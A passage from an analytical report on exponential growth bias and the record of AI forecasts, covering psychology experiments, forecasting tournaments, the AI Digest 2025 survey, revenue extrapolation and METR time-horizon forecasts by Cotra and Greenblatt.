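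The table also shows that no single β fits everybody, or even the same group on two questions. With α = 1, the median answer implies a β of 0.63 for growth of 9% a day and 0.39 for growth of 26%. Levy and Tasoff's mixture does no better, since the weight on the exponential is 15% for the slower growth and less than 1% for the faster, where the straight-line answer would be about 8,600 cases. People miss a larger part of the growth when it is faster, so a β measured in one experiment does not carry over to another setting.

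Students had even more trouble with a change in the growth rate. Schonger and Sele asked how many infections a country would avoid in 30 days if it slowed the spread from the faster rate to the slower one. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 among students given the percentages and 82,000 among students given the doubling times. The second group's median answers for the fast and slow spread were 256,000 and 15,000, which differ by about three times the 82,000 infections they thought the country would avoid. Schonger and Sele concluded that answers about the slowdown were more biased than they would expect from the answers about the two growth rates. When they asked how much time the country would gain, the two groups' median answers were 60 and 50 days, and the correct answer was 50.

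AI forecasts often come in the easier form. METR publishes a doubling time, and forecasters usually want to know when horizons will reach a month or a year. A seven-month doubling time is the same as growth of 3.3 times a year, but a reader who sees only the yearly figure and wants to know how long horizons will be in 2030 faces the harder form.

### Logarithmic axes and noisy points

Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so a person can extend it with a ruler. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested whether using such an axis helps people extrapolate. After a short explanation of linear and logarithmic axes, 122 volunteers each saw 20 graphs, half with each type of axis. The graphs showed the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic, and the volunteers estimated the number of cases on day 30. The vertical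 axis ran either to 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or to 10,000, as it would on a chart that also showed a country further into its outbreak.

The volunteers did worst with a linear axis that ran to 10,000, where the early growth looks almost flat. With a logarithmic axis, the range made no difference. Estimates made with the logarithmic axis were more accurate than those made with a linear axis for the two slowest-growing epidemics, and close to correct for the slowest, which grew by an average of 31% a day. At higher growth rates, the logarithmic axis had little advantage over a linear axis with a suitable range.

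Hutzler and colleagues made the epidemics in their experiment slow gradually, as COVID-19 did. Daily growth started at 100% and ended between 22% and 29%. The curves flattened a little even on the logarithmic axis, so a volunteer who expected all growth to slow would have done well. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of how people extend a pure exponential.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots of linear or exponential trends, with more or less noise, on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Some people pointed to where the trend would go and others gave a number. Participants extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias, but they underestimated noisy exponential trends whether they pointed or gave a number. The researchers could explain the results by supposing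 that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic, which also steepens but much more slowly.

That mistake is easy to make because a quadratic exactly fits the last three numbers of Wagenaar's series, 20, 55 and 148. Five years later, however, the quadratic reaches only about 1,480, while the exponential reaches 22,000.

People underestimated the growth less when the axis was logarithmic, when the curve had no noise, and when they knew more mathematics. Charts of AI progress usually use a logarithmic axis, but their data are always noisy.

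A logarithmic axis can also mislead. *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, an experiment with participants from the humanities and the formal sciences, found that linear and logarithmic axes can both strongly affect how people interpret a graph when the context doesn't suit them. A reader who overlooks the labels on a logarithmic chart could easily take a straight line to mean that next year will add about as many hours as last year did.

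### Warnings, expertise and practice

Knowing about the bias does not remove it. At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele asked the students who had predicted case numbers how well the others had done. Of those who had worked with percentages, 83% correctly thought that most of the others had answered too low, but 90% of this group had answered too low themselves.

Schonger and Sele, reviewing earlier work, note that teaching partly reduced the bias in some experiments and had almost no effect in others. Lammers and colleagues got clear results from two small interventions. In one, they told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Those participants described the recent past as a more steeply bending curve than the others did, but the warning only partly corrected the error.

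In their other intervention, every participant learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Some gave only the final figure. Others first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final figures were 173% higher.

The early experiments found no benefit from going one step at a time. But Wagenaar's participants had to work out the growth factor themselves, and anyone who got it wrong would get the wrong answer at any step size. The Americans already knew the factor, and each step was exactly one doubling. Intermediate steps probably help people apply a growth rate but do little to help them find it.

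Lammers and colleagues suspected the subject mattered too, because the virus threatened their participants personally and filled the news. They cite Keren's research in Israel, where people who had lived through the high inflation of the early 1980s were more receptive to information that helped them overcome the bias. Experience alone seems to help less. Banerjee and colleagues compared participants by how far the epidemic had advanced in their own country. The median participant missed 30% of the first week's growth in countries with fewer than 100 cases and 57% in countries with 1,000 or more. Banerjee and colleagues had no explanation, but wondered whether hope or messages that the epidemic's end was near played a part. People in the two groups of countries may also have differed in other ways.

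Ciccione and colleagues found less bias among people with more mathematical knowledge. But Lammers and colleagues cite experiments in which mathematically sophisticated people and people with relevant experience also showed the bias, including a comparison of laypeople and experts on the effects of economic growth. Paying people for accurate answers has not removed the bias either.

People are also poor judges of when they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) let participants pay for help with the arithmetic. The amount participants were willing to pay was barely related to how much the help would improve their answers. Some of their errors were conceptual, so help with arithmetic couldn't fix them. Levy and Tasoff also found overconfidence. Lammers and colleagues report that people who consistently assume linear growth are especially confident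 in their forecasts.

In most of these experiments, participants got no feedback on their errors before they tried again. AI forecasters get some feedback from a new data point every few weeks, but it arrives slowly for anyone predicting several years ahead.

### Which curve people expect

Psychologists who study function learning do give feedback. In their experiments, a participant sees one quantity, often as the length of a bar on a screen, guesses a second quantity that depends on it, and then sees the correct value. Over many rounds, people can learn quite complicated relationships without seeing a graph or a formula. The experimenters then test them on values outside the range they practised on.

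In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) trained people on linear, quadratic and exponential functions. Participants continued the trends in roughly the right direction, but followed the curved functions less accurately outside the practised range than inside it. The researchers explained this with a model in which people remember individual examples, which lets them reproduce any curve within the practised range, and extend a straight line from the nearest examples when a new value lies beyond it.

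Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, studied what relationship people expect before they have much evidence. They arranged people in chains, where each person learned a function from examples and their test answers became the next person's training examples. Each learner distorts the function a little toward what they expect, and the distortions add up. The chains started with a rising line, a falling line, a curve or random points, but most ended with a rising straight line after only a few learners.

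When people have little information, they seem to expect a rising straight line. But the function-learning tasks concern how one quantity depends on another, and people may have different expectations about how something grows over time. Participants in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, who forecast an actual epidemic, expected a curve that steepened.

People sometimes continue even a straight line at less than its full slope. Eggleton (1982), in *Intuitive time-series extrapolation*, was among the first to document that forecasts from a rising series tend to lie below the trend line. Later researchers called this trend damping. It also occurs with falling series, where forecasts come out too high.

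Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend damping*, tested three explanations. People might start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend. They might drift towards the average of the other trends they saw in the same session. Or they might have learned from everyday experience that trends tend to fade.

In two experiments, Harvey and Reimers found that people overshot when a series was already slowing down or had only a shallow slope. This contradicted the first explanation, because someone who adjusts too little for a trend can't overshoot it. Forecasts did shift with the other series in the session, which was consistent with the second explanation. But in a third experiment, a large number of people each made only one forecast, so no other series could influence them, and both the damping and the overshooting remained. Harvey and Reimers concluded that damping is at least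 partly an adaptation to the trends people meet outside the laboratory.

Exponential growth bias may partly reflect a reasonable expectation that rapid growth will slow. That expectation is often right, because bacteria run out of food and epidemics run out of people to infect. Professional forecasters also damp trends on purpose. In a widely used method from Gardner and McKenzie's *Forecasting trends in time series* (1985), each predicted change is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

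If a time horizon is now 5 hours and has been doubling every seven months, applying the method to its logarithm with the fraction set at 0.9 gives 0.9 of a doubling in the next seven months, 0.81 in the seven after that, and so on. After 35 months the forecast is 64 hours, compared with 160 for the plain exponential. The future doublings add up to nine, so the forecast levels off at 2,560 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work.

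Whether damping is a mistake depends on the task. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", so a damped answer was wrong. People forecasting real events have no assurance that growth will continue. They may forecast low because they don't grasp exponential growth or because they have thought about it and expect it to end, and the forecast alone isn't enough to tell which.

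### What carries over to AI forecasters

None of these experiments used AI capability data. Their participants were mostly students and online workers, who answered quickly, without tools, about subjects they had not studied. The people who publish AI forecasts know the field and fit their curves with regression software. The software applies the full exponent, so the arithmetic part of the bias disappears.

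Forecasters who use software for the calculation still have to choose the curve and decide how long it will hold. If an exponential model's output seems absurdly high, they can shorten the forecast period, add a ceiling or trust the model less. That could be good judgement about a trend that will fade, or it could be the same tendency to underestimate exponential growth. The laboratory experiments can't separate the two, because the experimenters fixed the true curve in advance or scored people on growth that had already happened, whereas AI forecasters disagree about what the true curve is.

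Logarithmic charts should reduce the error in forecasts of exponential trends, because they show these trends as straight lines, which people extend well. But a superexponential trend bends upward even on a logarithmic axis, much as an exponential does on an ordinary chart. The experiments suggest that people would tend to continue it too straight, especially when the points are noisy. This is an inference from simpler tasks, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

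## Forecasting contests and surveys checked against results

Since 2022, researchers have compared several sets of group forecasts about AI with what happened. Most of the forecasters knew more about AI or forecasting than the participants in the laboratory experiments. They had time to look things up, and some could win money. They still guessed too low on many benchmark scores and on company revenue, but too high on several other measures.

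### Two hard benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Most later discussion concerns two of the benchmarks. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to postgraduate level.

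| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 | Result in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, found that both 2022 results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they had predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

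The forecasts for MATH follow a nearly logistic path, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by about the same factor every year. The forecasters expected the odds to double in the first year, from 0.07 to 0.15, and the score to exceed 50% by 2025, which would require the odds to nearly double again in each of the three remaining years. The odds actually rose 14-fold in the first year, a jump the forecasters missed, and 2.3-fold in the second, close to the pace they had assumed.

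The jump came from a single Google model, Minerva, whose score came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the official record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were. That does not explain the miss on MATH, because Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit, and they gave MATH only about a 25% chance of passing 50% by 2026. A wider distribution would have been reasonable, because scores on new benchmarks had jumped before. One commenter on Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

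*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts for the second year. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best, just ahead of Steinhardt himself. The Hypermind forecasters did worst. In July 2022, their median forecast for the top score on the MMLU benchmark a year later was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the advantages of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

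*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes the one-hour exercise with a research group that produced Steinhardt's forecast. Besides looking at overall trends, the group listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as better prompting, more training data and larger models, and estimated how many points each could add. Steinhardt thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. The actual gain was 18 points, partly because larger models usually also train on more data, an effect the group had not listed.

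### Superforecasters, experts and a prize tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on various global risks. Over four months, they made forecasts, argued with each other and revised their numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Four of them concerned AI performance. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

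| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Improvements in the same language models drove all four misses, so they are not independent. Some of the superforecasters' error also came from outdated information. Steinhardt found that in the first round of the tournament they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, apparently because they had not heard of Minerva, which had already scored 50%. They raised their forecasts in the final round.

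Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favors such algorithms.

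The same people overestimated growth in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI, and Metaculus ran a tournament on them with cash prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution for each of the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. If a crowd has no bias, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of its distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. The 69 results were consistent with that pattern, so the crowd showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress.

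The crowd's errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. It underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, but by so little that chance could explain the error. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. Several questions about computing power concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

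The crowd did only slightly better than someone who spreads their probability evenly over the allowed range, and much worse than Metaculus usually does on numerical questions. Its accuracy did not fall as the forecast period got longer.

### Researchers' dates for milestones

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry as well as a person. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By then, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. The researchers had predicted 2023 for the history essay, which Alexander judged exactly right. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language and programming was faster than the researchers expected, while progress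 in games and robotics was slower.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended, reached five of the nine. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for several milestones that AI had already reached. For example, they expected AI to play poker at the level of a World Series champion in 2027, but a program had done so in 2019.

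Alexander suggests that the researchers named a waiting time that felt about right for a hard problem, rather than working out a date. People who do this say "in six years" whenever they are asked, so their predicted dates move one year later every year. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between the zero years expected if people stick to a date and the six expected if they stick to a waiting time.

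The researchers' answers about human-level AI also suggest that few had a worked-out model. In 2016, their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When Grace asked about the full automation of every occupation, defined in nearly the same way, the median was 2138. These forecasts aren't based on any curve, so the good results of 2016 are weak evidence that the researchers understood the trend.

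### The AI Digest survey of 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project asked people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. The questions covered five benchmarks related to AI research, the revenue of three AI companies, OpenAI's own risk ratings and public concern. Epoch AI describes most of the 421 respondents as fairly junior. While 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths of those had five years or less. Respondents also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

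Binksmith, Dean and Lifland published the forecasts in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (May 2025), and Epoch AI compared them with the results after the year ended. About a third of respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. The last column shows how often those ranges contained it.

| Measure | Latest figure shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
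|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
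| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The benchmark forecasts look good overall, with two nearly exact, two too low and one too high. But the FrontierMath forecast, a median of 40%, was nearly exact partly by accident, because it pooled two groups whose medians were both wrong. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Of the 413 ranked participants, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

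A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI went through their reasons. They had assumed very different curves, or none.

On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the "steep part of the s-curve", and they predicted a score close to 90%, where they expected the benchmark to saturate. They were right that the curve had a ceiling, but a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90% is steepest at 45%, which the best models had already passed, so progress should already have been slowing. Epoch AI isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%. Flawed questions probably affect only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model.

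On RE-Bench, which scores models against a solution by human experts, respondents with middling forecasts tended to extrapolate earlier rates of improvement. Their answers differed, and it is not always clear which data they used. Some forecasts were above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had not considered the maximum. Several respondents who gave low forecasts described them as naive guesses.

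The largest miss on a benchmark was 20 points, on Cybench. Epoch AI found that some respondents didn't extrapolate its scores and only remarked that the tasks were hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Respondents also started from an outdated figure. Binksmith and colleagues had told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given 72%, so the outdated figure accounts for about half of the miss.

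The result for OSWorld is harder to interpret because its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Respondents who gave low forecasts had expected the tasks to need visual skills that language models lacked, but models can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen.

Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

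The organisers ran a new survey for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It closed on 25 January 2026, and they will score it after the year ends.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Annualised revenue is a company's latest monthly revenue times 12. The three companies' combined figure was nearly twice the median forecast, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. Respondents may have started from too low a figure, assumed too little growth, or both.

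The starting figure of $4.7 billion was a sum of numbers from different months. OpenAI's share, $3.6 billion, dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic.

A respondent who took $4.7 billion to be the figure for the end of 2024 would have reached the median forecast of $16 billion by expecting revenue to grow 3.4-fold in a year. Starting from the correct $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given $21.8 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. For such a respondent, the outdated figure and the low growth rate each account for about half of the error, contributing factors of 1.36 and 1.40.

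A more careful respondent would have noticed that most of the $4.7 billion dated from August and allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. Growing 3.4-fold in 16 months is equivalent to growing 2.5-fold a year, which fits the "2-3× per year" that Epoch AI found in many of the explanations. Actual growth over those 16 months was equivalent to about fourfold a year, so this respondent's miss would have come entirely from underestimating the growth rate. Epoch AI also concludes that the old figure can't fully explain the miss, since even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

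Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which is lower when a company is growing. Epoch AI thinks this was not a major cause, because the figures in the survey were annualised. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year.

One figure in the survey did cover a full year, however. OpenAI had projected revenue of $11.6 billion for the whole of 2025. If revenue grows steadily by a factor g during a year, the annualised figure at the end of the year is

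R = T · ln g/(1 − 1/g)

where T is the year's total. With T at $11.6 billion, R is $16.1 billion if revenue doubles during the year and $19.1 billion if it triples. OpenAI's own projection therefore implied that OpenAI alone would reach about $16 billion or more, which was the median forecast for all three companies together. The organisers had pointed out that the projection implied an annualised figure above $11.6 billion, but not how far above. Respondents either discounted the projection or did not work out what it meant.

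### A pilot on threefold acceleration

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI progress would speed up sharply. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting gave probabilities for a change in the curve itself, whereas most of the forecasts above concern how far a measure will rise.

They estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples effective compute.

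A threefold acceleration in this sense is very large. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year instead, reaching in two years the millionfold increase that would otherwise take six. On a logarithmic axis, the line would become three times as steep.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants also gave forecasts for the case where AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Participants would have learned little from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, where tasks take about a day, because many already expected one by 2027.

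The two groups still disagreed widely about what acceleration would lead to. The superforecasters' median probabilities for four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. METR calls the results only suggestive. With eight experts, the median depends on the middle two forecasts, and on some questions participants differed by several orders of magnitude. The period in the question has not ended, so nobody can score the forecasts yet.

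### Testing for exponential growth bias

If AI forecasters have the bias that psychologists found in the laboratory, they should underestimate quantities that grow exponentially, and the error should increase with the growth rate and the length of the forecast.

Benchmark scores are a poor test of this because they can't keep growing exponentially. Someone who extended an exponential perfectly would predict scores above 100%, and someone with a strong bias might be right by chance. The misses also have other explanations. Scores on MATH and FrontierMath each jumped with a single model, which no smooth curve through the earlier scores would have predicted. On Cybench, respondents had outdated information and doubted that companies would publish their results.

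Revenue has no such ceiling, and respondents saw enough earlier figures to extrapolate. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion in ten months, a rate of 3.4-fold a year. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 6.3-fold a year. Continuing both trends to the end of 2025 and leaving xAI at its $0.1 billion gives a total of about $25 billion, which would also have been too low, by nearly a fifth.

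The median respondent expected a 3.4-fold increase where the trend implied 5.3-fold, which gives a β (the share of the exponent taken into account) of 0.74. If a respondent thought all the figures dated from the end of 2024, β is 0.89. Both values are much closer to 1 than the 0.2 or less in the early experiments, or the 0.58 for epidemic forecasts in the study by Banerjee and colleagues. They rest on a handful of reported figures, and the median may not reflect how any particular person reasoned, but they suggest at most a mild bias over about a year.

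Longer forecasts in the XPT were further below the trend. Participants predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, as Planned Obsolescence points out. Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's. Epoch estimated that the largest run in 2023 cost $60 million and projected from historical trends that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, which would bring the cost in 2030 to between $465 million and $5.6 billion. The superforecasters' growth rates ranged from about 6% to 11% a year up to 2050, and the experts' from about 6% to 20%.

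The participants' written reasons suggest that many of them had considered exponential growth and rejected it, although their forecasts look like exponential growth bias. Some thought the trend had already ended, because the cost of the largest runs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected cheaper computing, a shortage of training data or tighter budgets to hold spending down. Epoch AI's estimates also drew on research that came out after the tournament.

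The evidence is clearer for a question about efficiency. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of 72% a year. One team calculated that if the trend continued, the total improvement would reach 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. The superforecasters' range for later growth was only 23% to 58% a year, and the experts' was 41% to 70%. One team wrote that such rapid improvement is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. At least some participants therefore extrapolated the trend correctly and then deliberately forecast slower growth.

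The Metaculus crowd overestimated growth in computing power, and XPT participants overestimated the growth of carbon removal by a factor of more than 30. A general inability to grasp exponential growth would have produced low forecasts in these areas too. Forecasters seem to have expected moderately fast growth across many fields, so they underestimated progress in language models and overestimated it in several other technologies.

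The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

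Counting from the opening of the survey, the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the long-run trend since 2019 but is much slower than the recent one. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues later reported for 50% horizons, 1.5 hours would grow to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. An expert who extended the older trend correctly would still have forecast far too low, so arithmetic errors don't explain this miss either.

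For the longer term, the panel expected the trend to slow sharply. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which an AI system would have an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes one and a quarter doublings, which would be complete in autumn 2027 if each took seven months. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly 30 to 40 months. The superforecasters' median year was 2028, which implies 10 to 20 months. These medians come from separate questions, and the median respondent may differ between them. Even so, the experts' two answers are hard to reconcile with any single exponential.

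## How individual forecasters and laboratory staff extrapolate

A survey's median doesn't show how any one person reached their number. A few forecasters publish dated explanations of their reasoning, so readers can later check which assumption was wrong. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt have done this several times, and both have later graded their own forecasts. Staff at AI companies have better data but publish much less.

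### From five hours to 24, then to 100

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR and writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, published forecasts for the end of that year. One was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at roughly five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Extending that trend for the 13 months or so between Opus 4.5's release in late November and the end of 2026 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra thought the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours, which she expected METR would be unable to measure accurately.

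Each of these figures implies a doubling time. Going from 5 hours to 24 in 13 months takes about 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.7 months. The 15-hour figure implies a doubling every 8.2 months, and the 40-hour figure implies one every 4.3 months.

Cotra's other forecasts also followed trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169, almost exactly what a straight line would give. She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $30.5 billion to $110 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, her best guess for growth in 2025, but it is a 3.6-fold increase, and a fivefold one would have given about $150 billion. In the AI Digest survey a year earlier, she had roughly tripled the organisers' outdated starting figure to forecast revenue of $17 billion, a little over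 half the actual result. She had guessed too high on most benchmarks in that survey.

By March 2026 Cotra thought her horizon forecast was much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence she guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed the human times for many of them. But Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Given very exact specifications, agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time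 at 24-hour tasks.

Cotra also had a reason to doubt the exponential itself. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project splits into parts fairly easily, and a project of several person-years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and the time horizon would grow superexponentially. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

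### Form, rate and width

The gap between 24 and 100 hours comes mostly from the growth rate and from Opus 4.6. Greenblatt puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, and at that pace 5 hours becomes 66 in 13 months. Opus 4.6 accounts for the rest, because it was above even this faster line. Its 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.5 months, becomes about 100 by the end of December. The form of the curve explains little of the gap, because an exponential and a gently steepening curve are almost the same over 13 months.

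The range was also too narrow. Cotra gave less than a 20% chance to a result above 40 hours, though continuing at the pace of 2025 would lead to 66. Measurement error alone could justify a range as wide as hers. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20. If the error is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the middle 60% of the distribution spans a factor of about 2.8, and Cotra's 15 to 40 hours spans a factor of 2.7. Some of that error affects every model on the same tasks equally and would cancel out, but her range still leaves little room for uncertainty about the growth rate.

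Still, 24 hours has so far been a better forecast of what METR would report than the revision. In May 2026, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR could measure. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer and harder tasks. Cotra had said in January that METR would need new tasks and that these would change the mix somewhat, so the result on the newer tasks is a fair answer to her question.

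Growth may have been faster than she assumed. Kinniment and colleagues found a much shorter doubling time than the 5.7 months her median implies. But the test also became harder, and a model's horizon probably comes out lower on harder tasks. This may have offset her low growth rate and left the January median close.

### Greenblatt's two reversals

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has revised his expectations of AI progress both up and down. He had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and starting much larger training runs. That might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours.

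Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Growth in 2025 was around 50% faster than the long-run rate, but the difference could have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3, with growth near the old pace since then. The post forecasts a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which leads to a two-week horizon around the start of 2028.

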